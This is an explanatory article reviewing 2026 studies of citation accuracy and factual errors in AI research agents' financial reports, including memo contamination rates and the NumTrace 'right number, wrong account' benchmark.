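The four agents date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated this audit with newer ones. The closest recent evidence is *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models in a common setup with web search, page visits and Python. More than 50 finance experts wrote the 123 questions and broke each model answer into separate criteria for the facts, the sources and the calculation.

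This lets the researchers count correct answers that lack full evidence. Across all 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17.5%) lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, with 8 of 92 (8.7%), followed by Claude Opus 5 with 9 of 91 (9.9%). Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, with 27 of 78 (34.6%).

These numbers look better than those for the 2025 agents, but they come from an easier test of sourcing. The judge model, GLM-5.1, read only the agent's response, not the pages it cited. An agent that named the right filing and gave the right figure would pass even if its link led to a different page. The questions also call for short answers, so the results don't measure how often a model would make errors in a long report. Within those limits the judge seems reliable, as it agreed well with eight finance experts on a sample of 50 responses (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and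 0 is chance).

One of the benchmark's questions shows why good sources aren't enough to make a claim accurate. It asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The reference answer, 85.278 / 117.70 = 72.45%, is correct for that ratio, and both inputs come from suitable documents. But the numerator includes Canada and the denominator doesn't, so an agent that reported the result as "Meta's share of the US market" would overstate that share.

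### Fourteen models and three tests

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from a team at PwC, covered more models and a wider range of topics. The team gave 14 models questions from two public benchmarks, one of research tasks and the other of facts that are hard to find on the web. The models could search and had to write a report with citations in the text.

The researchers wrote a parser to extract the claims instead of asking a language model to do it. Most models write in Markdown, a simple format that marks links and headings with symbols. The parser cleans up the text, removes any code and builds a tree of the document's parts, in which it can find citations in several styles. It then splits the text into sentences and attaches citations to them. It also attaches a citation at the end of a passage to any earlier sentences in the passage that have none. The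 parser gives the same result every time and can't miscopy a link, as a language model might.

Each pair of a sentence and a source then goes through three tests. The first checks whether the link opens. In the second, a language model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence. In the third, called Fact Check, a model judges whether the page supports the specific facts. A fact fails if it is contradicted, absent or uncertain. Suppose a report gives Norvane's revenue and links to an article about its new factory that doesn't include the figure. The link works and the topic may be close enough, but the sentence fails the third test.

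For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant. The pages supported the facts attributed to them much less often. The rate was 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, between 45% and 59% for eight other models, and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. The three open models often failed to produce a report with valid citations.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from its predecessor's 77%. Claude Sonnet improved from 52% for version 4.5 to 59% for version 4.6.

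The paper reports 130 questions, but each model probably answered only 30. Each model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3% (25 of 30) or 16.7% (5 of 30), and neither of those percentages is possible with 130 questions. Thirty questions per model still yield hundreds of citations, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

The parser's rules may also lower the scores. If an agent cites a source only for the last sentence of a paragraph, the parser also tests that source against the earlier sentences, and they may fail. Sentences that need two sources may fail too, because the method scores each source separately. If a report compares Norvane's revenue with a competitor's and cites both companies' filings, a strict judge would fail both citations because each filing supports only half of the sentence, even though together they support all of it.

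### Paywalls, cut-off pages and judge errors

A checker can also fail a good citation because it can't read the page. Onweller and colleagues count a link as broken if a paywall or bot protection blocks the request. Few of the links from commercial models failed, so this can't have affected the first test much. A paywall that shows the headline and first paragraph is harder to detect. The link works and the topic is right, but the figure is in the part only subscribers can see, so the citation fails the third test.

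Paywalls could affect a large share of sources in some fields. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), 37% of the real scientific papers that research agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. No matching figure exists for company reports. Filings are free, but much financial news is not, and Haque and colleagues' list of high-trust sources includes Reuters.

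Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open pages that had refused their program, and 99.7% were live, so they had been right not to count such refusals as failures. *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark for research reports, has its judge give one verdict on the original citation and another on the fact itself, which other sources may confirm. The judge is instructed that "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." The two verdicts distinguish a true claim with a bad link from an invented one.

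Cut-off pages may be a bigger problem for finance. In the PwC study, the relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't state whether the same limit applied to Fact Check. If it did, a correct citation to a 10-K would almost always fail, because the first 800 words of a 10-K are mostly the cover page and the table of contents. Those pages would show that the document concerns the right company, but they wouldn't confirm its revenue. The limit would therefore produce the pattern that the study found, with high relevance and low support.

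Then there are the judge's own errors. The researchers calibrated the Fact Check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they give no rate of agreement. The effect of errors depends on their direction. If a share *s* of citations truly support their claims, and the judge passes a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, the measured score is

m = a × s + b × (1 − s).

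GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad citations, the true share of good citations is 47.1%, almost the same. If the judge instead rejects a fifth of the good citations and never passes a bad one, the true share is 59.6% for GPT-5.4 and 96%, rather than 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5. No one knows which case is closer to the truth, so the scores are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how many citations are bad.

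*Who is the Agent to Blame* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by taking the text of each source from the agent's log. The log holds what the agent received when it wrote the report, so paywalls and later changes to a page didn't matter. Even so, the citations from three open-source research systems supported only 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed them. The paper's method for classifying an agent's errors matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The method left out tables, where company reports put most of their numbers.

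Some of the errors in the second system, MS-Agent, were placeholder citations in the finished reports, which cited the number of one of the system's internal notes instead of a document. These reports covered general topics, but a company report from the same system could have the same fault.

### Does more searching weaken citations?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agents could search. They capped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at between 2 and 150 tool calls, where each call is one action such as a search. In both models, the share of citations that passed Fact Check fell:

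| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links worked and the pages were relevant throughout. The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", but this figure is in percentage points, the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6.

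The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources finds it harder to keep the facts straight. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the difficulty of the claims probably changed along with the number of sources. An agent with two tool calls can't find much, so it probably writes a short report with a few simple claims. With 150 it can attempt harder ones, including comparisons that need several sources, and the parser's rules may penalise those.

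GPT-5.4's results don't fall steadily with the number of sources either. More than half of the drop came between 2 and 10 calls, when there was still little to overload the model. Support then declined slowly up to 100 calls and fell sharply at 150. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and the number behind the first, 78.6%, could be very small. If it were 11 out of 14, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Even so, the fall to 16.7% is too large to be chance.

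Other studies suggest that agents often read too little of their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often a report's conclusions go further than the cited evidence allows. The logs show that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts, whose median length for Luna was 585 characters.

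The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5, though it should have risen if too much text were the problem. When the researchers also prompted the models to match their claims to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but there was almost no such link within a single system. This study scored broad conclusions, mostly on scientific topics, so it doesn't directly contradict the PwC result on specific facts.

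Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, one that fits on a laptop. The model wrote short cited reports on 63 research questions, and the experiment varied only how much of each source it saw. The cited source supported 45% of claims when the model saw 400 characters per source and 58% when it saw 1,500, even though the reports written with the longer excerpts contained more claims.

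In finance, the number of tool calls doesn't predict poor sourcing across models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol made the most calls, averaging 62 per question, and had the smallest share of correct answers without full evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 24 calls and had the largest share. This is weaker evidence than the PwC experiment, which compared each model with itself, but it counts against a general rule that more searching leads to worse sourcing.

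A narrower version of the overload idea, that models make more mistakes when they merge sources, has better support. Hirsch and colleagues checked each component of the three systems against its own input. In MS-Agent, the small model GPT-5 nano summarised one page at a time and made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while the larger GPT-5 mini wrote whole chapters from many notes and made mistakes in 61.6%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for excerpts from single pages and 62.0% for summaries that combined all the pages from one search. Most of GPT-5 mini's mistakes (78%) were statements that its notes didn't fully support, not lost or incomplete citations.

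As a simple fix, the researchers had AI-Q write its report from the original excerpts instead of the merged notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality score hardly changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 5-point gain could be partly due to chance. About three claims in ten were still unsupported after the change.

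## Audits that check whole memos against the company's filings

Luo and colleagues had their agents write from a closed source bundle, so dead links and paywalls can't explain the errors in the memos. Unlike the citation audits, the study also counts how many memos contain at least one claim that the filings contradict. The researchers call these memos *contaminated*.

### Writing and checking 1,440 memos

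The study covers 30 large US companies, three from each of ten sectors, over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. This gives 360 cases, and each of four systems wrote a memo on every case. Two were command-line agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash, received all the documents in a single prompt and answered once. The researchers estimate that a memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 cents with Qwen.

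A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims, from both the prose and the tables. It recorded each claim's location and type, because the type determines how the claim is checked. For a figure from the current quarter, the checker looks for a matching value in a store of facts extracted from the bundle. For a comparison, it also looks for the earlier value, and for a growth rate, it redoes the calculation. For an explanation, such as "sales rose because of higher prices", it searches the documents for the same explanation. It compares statements about the outlook with the company's forecasts, known as guidance.

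Checks that recalculate percentages need to allow for rounding. One memo gave Apple's quarterly net sales as $102.5 billion, up 7.9% from $94.9 billion. Those rounded figures give 8.0%, so a checker that required an exact match would reject a claim that is probably correct.

The checker follows fixed rules and doesn't ask a language model for a verdict. Its insistence on evidence about the same period and measure should keep false alarms down, but it leaves a lot of claims in the middle columns:

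| Agent | Verified | Partially verified | Not applicable | Unverified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 47.37% | 26.56% | 19.11% | 5.19% | 1.77% |
| Claude | 37.27% | 42.48% | 8.40% | 10.57% | 1.28% |
| DeepSeek | 45.79% | 35.46% | 9.67% | 7.92% | 1.17% |
| Qwen | 44.04% | 37.44% | 10.62% | 6.71% | 1.19% |

The checker refuted fewer than 2% of each agent's claims, but it left between 32% (Codex) and 53% (Claude) unverified or only partially verified. Opinions and disclaimers lower the refuted rate because they count towards the total but can't be refuted. Without them, the rate is about 2.2% for Codex and 1.3% to 1.4% for the others.

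### From 1% of claims to 40% of memos

A memo makes some 50 or 60 claims, so even a low error rate gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim has the same probability *p* of being refuted, independently of the others. A memo with *n* claims then escapes with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of contamination is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For Codex, *p* is 0.0177 and *n* averages 63.2, which gives 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. For DeepSeek, with *p* = 0.0117 and *n* = 48.4, it gives about 43%. Luo and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and don't use it to predict anything, but it makes a useful benchmark for what they observed:

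| Agent | Claims per memo | Contaminated if errors were independent | Contaminated in fact | Refuted claims per contaminated memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

All four agents contaminated fewer memos than the formula predicts, and Codex far fewer, because its errors cluster in particular memos. Codex had the highest share of clean memos (63%) but also wrote 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, while no other agent wrote more than one. The contamination rates are too close to rank the agents, since a four-point gap between samples of 360 could easily be due to chance.

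Refuted claims cluster in Codex memos. A contaminated Codex memo contains three on average, so a reader who finds one has good reason to distrust the rest. Most contaminated DeepSeek memos contain only one, which is harder to find. If a reader checks ten claims at random, the chance of finding a single wrong claim among 48 is 21%, and the chance of finding at least one of three among 63 is 41%. Ten random checks would therefore miss every error in most contaminated memos of either kind.

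If errors are independent, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.1%, less than a tenth of the rates in this study, for 95% of 50-claim memos to have no errors.

Asking another model to proofread the memo may not help much either. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests models on *FinED-Bench*, a set of 973 financial documents with 4,123 marked errors. The models' F1 scores, which fall when a model misses errors or flags correct text, dropped from 40.16% to 16.66% as the documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. The memos are shorter than 2,500 words, so a proofreading model might do somewhat better on them.

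### Codex's false "not disclosed"

A third of Codex's refuted claims (132 of 402) are statements that the company did not disclose a metric when the bundle contains it. Qwen made two such statements, and Claude and DeepSeek made none. Without these statements, Codex's refuted rate would be 1.19%, the same as Qwen's. Every agent's other refuted claims are wrong values or growth rates.

The prompt probably contributed to this. Its instructions were to write that information was not disclosed if the agents couldn't find it, and not to infer it. This is a sensible precaution against invented numbers, but an agent that overlooks a figure and follows the instructions will make a false statement about the company, which is worse than leaving a gap.

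The Home Depot memo repeats its false statement about comparable sales (roughly, sales at stores open for at least a year) in three sections. The missing figure, growth of 0.8%, matters because the memo also reports that net sales rose 14.1% in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024. That quarter had an extra week, which added about $2.5 billion of sales (The Home Depot, 2026). This was about half of the $4.9 billion increase, and much of the rest presumably came from the company's acquisition of SRS, a distributor. A reader of the memo would see that net sales grew by 14% but wouldn't learn that sales at existing stores had barely grown. I consider this a serious error, even though it doesn't involve an incorrect number.

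The checker extracted 47 claims from this memo and refuted seven, but the seven repeat only four statements. Three are about comparable sales, two are about sales per retail square foot, and one each concerns sales inside and outside the United States. Home Depot's later release repeats the 2024 quarter's figures for comparison, which makes it possible to test some of the labels:

| Claim in the memo | Checker's label | Home Depot's own figures |
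|---|---|---|
| Comparable sales growth not disclosed | Refuted | 0.8%, so the claim is false |
| Average ticket (the average purchase) of $89.11 | Unverified | $89.11, so the claim is true |
| 400.4 million customer transactions | Partially verified | 400.4 million, so the claim is true |
| Operating cash flow of $19.8 billion | Verified | $19.81 billion for the whole year, not the quarter |

The cash flow label is the most worrying because the memo lists $19.8 billion as the current period's figure, a few rows below quarterly sales of $39.7 billion, and the checker passed it. The checker also gave partial credit to the three product lines with annual sales figures, and to a sentence stating that no listed driver had declined, which comes right after a 0.3% decline in decor sales. The agent's only source was the bundle, so the $89.11 was almost certainly in the bundle and the checker missed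 it.

Some of the refutations are doubtful too. For the comparable sales claim, the checker's record lists the metric it found as "net_sales". The quoted passage includes the 0.8%, so the verdict is right, but the checker might have refuted the claim on the same match even if the passage had given only net sales. Home Depot's later release doesn't give quarterly U.S. sales in dollars. If the 2024 release didn't either, the memo was right to call that figure undisclosed.

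Codex's errors may cluster because it used a program to fill in a memo template. A phrase such as "customer transactions were 400.4 million where disclosed" reads like template text, and Codex, a coding agent, could have written such a program. A single failed lookup would then cause errors in every section that used the same field. This is a guess, because the study doesn't describe how Codex composed the memos. The checker could also produce clusters if it misreads a company's table and refutes every claim that depends on it.

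### Four patterns of error

The labels record whether a claim holds up but not how it went wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore had an investment practitioner read some of the memos by Codex, Claude and DeepSeek closely against their sources. The practitioner found four recurring patterns, which can overlap:

- **Time.** The memo describes something from outside the reporting period, often as an established fact.
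- **Unit.** The source has the figure, but the memo gets its size or direction wrong, for example by turning a fall into a rise. The name is a little misleading, since the error needn't involve units such as millions.
- **Context.** The agent used the right document but the wrong place in it. In one case it swapped two neighbouring rows of a guidance table.
- **Concept.** The memo treats two different measures as one, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow.

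Home Depot's accounts show how much the last of these can matter. In fiscal 2024, its operating cash flow was $19.8 billion. Subtracting capital expenditures of $3.5 billion gives free cash flow of $16.3 billion.

The practitioner didn't count the cases, so nobody knows which pattern is the most common. But the reading suggests that the checker's search of guidance documents is weak. That search refuted none of the 77,272 claims, for any agent, which is suspicious even if another check caught the swapped guidance rows that the practitioner found.

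The count of refuted claims can also miss time errors. The agents wrote in June and August 2026 about quarters as far back as early 2023, and their training data may well have covered later events. Suppose a memo on Norvane's first quarter of 2023 mentions that the company closed a factory that August. Nothing in the first-quarter documents contradicts this, so the claim will probably be marked unverified, even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it. This fault may be rarer in real use, because an agent writing on the morning of an earnings release cannot know what happens later. But the models may also have seen some of the older filings in training, which would make these memos more accurate than memos on new results.

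### How reliable the labels are

The researchers checked parts of the pipeline by hand. In a sample of 500 extracted claims, all preserved the memo's meaning and 96% had the right boundaries, but only 91% had the right type. The type determines which check a claim receives.

Reviewers also examined 200 claims labeled refuted, 50 from each agent, and confirmed the label for 188 of them (94%). The main finding holds despite these errors. In the worst case, where refuted labels are wrong as often as the reviewers found and every wrong label is the only refuted label in its memo, contamination would still be about 30% for Codex and 35% to 38% for the other agents.

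Errors that the checker missed are a bigger problem. The researchers sampled 500 claims labeled "verified", screened them for missing numbers, and reviewed the 22 flagged claims and 120 of the others. The November 4, 2026 version of the paper describes this audit but has placeholders such as X1 and Y1 instead of results, so there is no published estimate of how often a verified claim is wrong. The checker verified 33,878 claims and refuted only 1,063, so if just over 3% of the verified labels are wrong, the true number of errors is double the reported number. The paper reports no audit of the 27,014 partially verified claims, which include the Home Depot product lines.

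### Similar audits and the missing human baseline

The closest comparison in finance is a test of shorter answers. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, put 230 real user requests, most of them in Chinese, to 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that runs the model and supplies its tools. They checked each claim against the agent's log and, where necessary, against outside evidence. They count a claim as hallucinated only if the log doesn't support it and outside evidence contradicts it. By that definition, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one. The same formula can be applied to their figures:

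| Model and harness | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Affected responses if independent | Affected responses in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 55.7 | 0.20% | 11% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 0.92% | 32% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 65% | 47.0% |

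Errors cluster here too, at least in the systems that make many of them. The share of responses containing an error also depends on how many claims the model makes, as the two DeepSeek rows show. With the Pi harness, DeepSeek had a lower error rate per claim than with WorkBuddy, but it made three times as many claims, and more of its responses contained an error.

GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem Codex had with GPT-5.5, because the tasks differ and errors copied from a bad source don't count as hallucinations in this study. One agent took an inflation rate of 3% from someone's reading notes on a book that gives about 2.5%, and the claim still counted as grounded. Newer models may well write memos with fewer errors, but someone would have to rerun the memo study to find out.

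Zhou and colleagues do address two weaknesses of the memo study. Experts reviewed a sample of 1,372 claims without support in the logs, regardless of the audit's verdict on them, and agreed with the audit on 91.6%. The scoring also takes materiality into account, deducting 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for one that overturns the main conclusion. The contamination rate, by contrast, treats a memo with one trivial error the same as a memo with six serious ones. The scoring also counts errors with the same root only once, so the three statements about Home Depot's comparable sales would count as one error.

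An audit from medicine shows how much such rates depend on how strict the checker is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined 565 notes that three AI products had written from medical consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. When they had a model review a sample of the candidate errors again under a more lenient instruction, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Luo and colleagues use a strict standard that counts only direct contradictions. Their memos average three to five unverified claims each, so a standard that counted those as failures would probably flag nearly every memo.

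The researchers didn't run any human analysts' memos through the checker, so it is unknown whether analysts would do better. Haque and colleagues did check professional reports, but many of the errors they found were due to rounding or conflicting evidence. In *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts’ DCF models*, Green, Hand and Zhang studied 120 valuation models that US brokers had published in 2012 and 2013. They estimate that the median model contained three errors of theory or execution and four questionable economic judgments. But a flawed valuation method is a different kind of error from a figure that the filings contradict. In medicine, Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

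A fair test for finance would need analysts to write from the same bundles as the agents, without interviews or paid databases.

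## A benchmark of right numbers with the wrong meaning

At the end of 2022, the investment firm Point72 and its affiliates together held 2,854,645 shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game publisher. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 when *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked it for the group's holding.

One firm in the group had reported 256 shares on its own Form 13F, and the model copied that number exactly, leaving out the rest of the group. A program that searches the filing for "256" would accept this answer, and although a program with an answer key would reject it, the result wouldn't show whether the model had miscopied a number or used one from the wrong firm. The researchers call this kind of error "right number, wrong account", and they built the NumTrace benchmark to measure how often agents make it. The practitioner who read memos for Luo and colleagues had noticed similar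 errors but didn't count them.

### Value, binding and support

NumTrace records each number's binding in five fields:

(entity, concept, period, unit, scope)

For one number in the benchmark, the entity is Oaktree Capital Management, the concept is the value of its position in a particular security, the period is the fourth quarter of 2024, the unit is US dollars, and the scope is Oaktree alone rather than a group of managers. The first four fields match the information in an XBRL tag. The benchmark adds scope because a firm and its group, or one executive and a whole pension plan, can have separate figures for the same concept.

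Each number in an agent's report then gets three verdicts. The *value* check asks whether the digits match the number printed in the cited source, allowing for rounding. It ignores factors of a thousand, so "$0.54 million" passes if the source has $542. If the agent calculated the number, the check asks whether it copied the inputs correctly and did the arithmetic correctly. The *binding* check compares the five fields, and each of them caught real errors:

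| Field | What the agent reported | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | 256 Take-Two shares for the Point72 group (GPT-6 Astra) | One firm's shares; the group had 2,854,645 |
| Concept | $4,892 million for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year (Claude Opus 5.5) | Only the long-term debt due within a year; the total was $4,955 million |
| Period | $7,832 million for the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | The figure in a first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
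| Unit | $0.54 million from a JPMorgan table of deferred pay (Claude Opus 5.5) | $542, because the table was in dollars and not thousands |

A claim passes the *support* check if the cited source is a primary filing that no later version has replaced, and if it backs both the number and its meaning. A claim that fails on value or binding therefore fails on support too. In one case, an agent relied on an old plan document that let Coca-Cola executives defer up to 100% of their pay. The proxy statement named in the question gives a limit of 95%.

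The benchmark counts each of these as one error, though they vary widely in size. The ExxonMobil figure is about 1% too low, while the true Point72 figure is more than 11,000 times the one reported. Some of the statements counted as errors are true. GPT-6 Astra also used the $4.89 billion for ExxonMobil, but correctly described it as long-term debt due within one year. It failed the binding check because the question asked for all debt due within a year, which also includes $63 million of bank loans.

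### Ten invented claims

For each scored claim *i*, let Vᵢ be 1 if it passes the value check and 0 if it doesn't, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. With N scored claims, the rate of right number, wrong account errors is

r = (1 / N) × [V₁(1 − B₁) + V₂(1 − B₂) + … + V_N(1 − B_N)].

Each term is 1 only when the value passes and the binding fails. Suppose an agent writes ten claims about the invented company Norvane Tools, and seven are right. The eighth labels nine-month revenue as third-quarter revenue, and the ninth labels adjusted net income as net income. Both pass on value and fail on binding. The tenth swaps two digits of a figure but describes it correctly, so it fails on value and passes on binding. The rate is therefore 2/10, or 20%.

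The error rate is 20%, which is the share of claims that pass on value (90%) minus the share that pass on both value and binding (70%). It can't be calculated from the separate pass rates of 90% for value and 80% for binding. If the agent had got the ninth claim right but also misdescribed the figure in the tenth, those pass rates would be the same, but the error rate would be only 10%. The researchers therefore have to keep both verdicts for every claim.

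The percentage is much larger when the errors are expressed as a share of failing claims. In the first version of the example, two of the three failing claims (67%) are "right number, wrong account" errors.

### Questions, documents and agents

The benchmark has 540 questions, and the answers come from a frozen set of 2,163 documents from EDGAR, so later amendments can't change them. The questions cover three types of filing:

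- **Financial statements (120 questions).** These ask about debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter figures at 30 large US companies.
- **Deferred compensation (200 questions).** These concern pay that executives at the same companies will receive later. Companies list it in the proxy statement, separately for each plan, under a rule called Item 402(i). Sixteen of the questions are controls about proxy statements that contain no such table.
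- **Form 13F (220 questions).** These ask what 30 investment managers, or the groups they belong to, held at the end of a quarter.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered every question once in early October 2026, following the same four stages. Each model first wrote up to six search queries, and a keyword search returned the five best passages for each query. The model then quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each answer, and wrote a short report with citations. A program ran the searches and did the arithmetic. The models had no web access and couldn't search again if a passage was missing.

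### Three traps in Form 13F

The first trap is a change in units. Managers used to round the value of their holdings to the nearest thousand dollars, so a $5 million position appeared as 5,000. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), every report filed since January 3, 2023 must give values to the nearest dollar, so the same position now appears as 5,000,000. An agent that compares the third and fourth quarters of 2022 without converting will report a thousandfold increase in an unchanged position.

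The quarter alone doesn't determine the unit, because a manager who corrects an early 2022 report after the switch has to use the new form. The SEC's own page is inconsistent, since its answer on how to correct an error still describes the total as "aggregate fair market value in thousands". The passages in NumTrace list holdings without a unit, so the agents had to infer it from the filing date.

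Managers don't always follow the rule either. For 13 combinations of manager and quarter, share prices imply that the manager used a different unit from the one the rule requires, but NumTrace's reference answers follow the rule. An agent that worked out the correct value from the share price could therefore be marked wrong. *An Examination of 13F Filings* (Anderson and Brockman, 2018) also found that market values in reports by large bank holding companies could be inaccurate, and that amended reports could be even less accurate than the originals.

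The second trap is that there are two kinds of amendment. A restatement replaces the original report, while a new-holdings amendment adds to it. Suppose a manager reports 100,000 Norvane shares, then restates the number as 90,000, and later adds 20,000 that it had left out. The manager held 110,000 shares, but an agent that reads only the original report gets 100,000, and one that adds up all three reports gets 210,000. The error in the original may also be deliberate. *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?* finds abnormal returns on restated holdings, which suggests that some funds misreport at first to hide their trading.

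GPT-6 Astra fell into the third trap, group membership, in the Point72 question. A parent company may report on behalf of its subsidiaries, or affiliated managers may file their own reports. If a manager shares control of a position with another manager that is large enough to have to file, it assigns that manager a number and enters it beside the position in Column 7. To find a group's total, an agent has to collect the reports of all the affiliated managers and use Column 7 to decide which rows count.

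### Most of the errors are about who holds the shares

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Each cell below gives the share of scored claims that passed on value, followed by the share that passed on binding:

| Questions about | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.5% / 98.2% | 99.6% / 99.3% | 91.6% / 92.5% |
| Deferred compensation | 100.0% / 99.0% | 99.1% / 99.7% | 98.4% / 93.7% |
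| Form 13F | 97.9% / 81.8% | 97.7% / 82.7% | 92.9% / 65.4% |
| All | 99.0% / 93.8% | 98.8% / 94.7% | 95.2% / 84.6% |

Claims that gave a correct number for the wrong account made up 6.2% of Claude's scored claims, 5.3% of GPT's and 14.9% of DeepSeek's. They were 81.8%, 77.2% and 67.5% of the models' failing claims, respectively.

Form 13F accounts for most of the gap between value and binding, but the traps weren't equally effective. These are the binding pass rates for the four kinds of 13F question:

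| 13F question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filer's position | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Change across the switch of units | 92.7% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
| A manager's three largest positions | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| A group's total | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Claude and GPT mostly handled the change of units. All three agents did badly on questions about groups, and in half of the "right number, wrong account" errors on these questions (86 of 172), the agent gave one filer's own position. For example, Claude gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the Prudential group, which had 28,526,203. A reader might question a holding of 256 shares, but a figure 19% too low looks plausible.

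The group scores are even worse than they look, because in 24 of the 60 group questions no other member's rows count and the group's total equals the filer's own. An agent that ignored the group and always gave the filer's own position would be right on 40% of the group questions. The agents seem to have done little better than that, though the comparison is rough because the pass rates count claims, not questions.

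The overall error rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions. Without the group questions, right-number, wrong-account errors fall to 2.7% of scored claims for Claude and 1.7% for GPT, but only to 11.3% for DeepSeek. A company report that never mentions who owns the shares would avoid the errors seen on the group questions.

The lack of XBRL tags in the holdings tables doesn't seem to explain the agents' poor results there. Most of the deferred compensation figures aren't tagged either, and the agents did about as well on those as on the financial statements. None of the agents saw any tags, and Zhu and colleagues haven't tested whether tags would help.

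An ordinary answer key would have caught most of these errors. Of the 374 that had a numerical reference answer, 337 gave a different number. The other 37 gave the right number for the wrong reason. In one, an agent correctly reported that Apple executives could defer up to 50% of a type of pay, but took the figure from the fiscal 2024 proxy statement instead of the fiscal 2022 one, and the limit was the same in both years. Readers of a new report don't have an answer key, so they need a checker that compares period, unit and entity directly, like the one Guan and colleagues built.

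### How much depends on the test's design

Some of the failures come from the search stage. In a separate trial with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. The agents wrote their own queries, so their coverage may have differed. Still, some of DeepSeek's mistakes on these questions look like the result of missing evidence. Asked for Jefferies' three largest positions and how each had changed, it left out the largest, a $796.5 million holding in an S&P 500 fund, and gave a correctly calculated change for Alphabet instead. An agent that could search again might have found the fund.

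The group result rests on only nine usable groups. The researchers resampled whole groups to allow for this and got 95% intervals for the pass rate of 29% to 68% for Claude, 22% to 64% for GPT and 29% to 59% for DeepSeek. The agents clearly have trouble with groups, but the sample is too small to tell whether they fail on a third of such claims or three-quarters.

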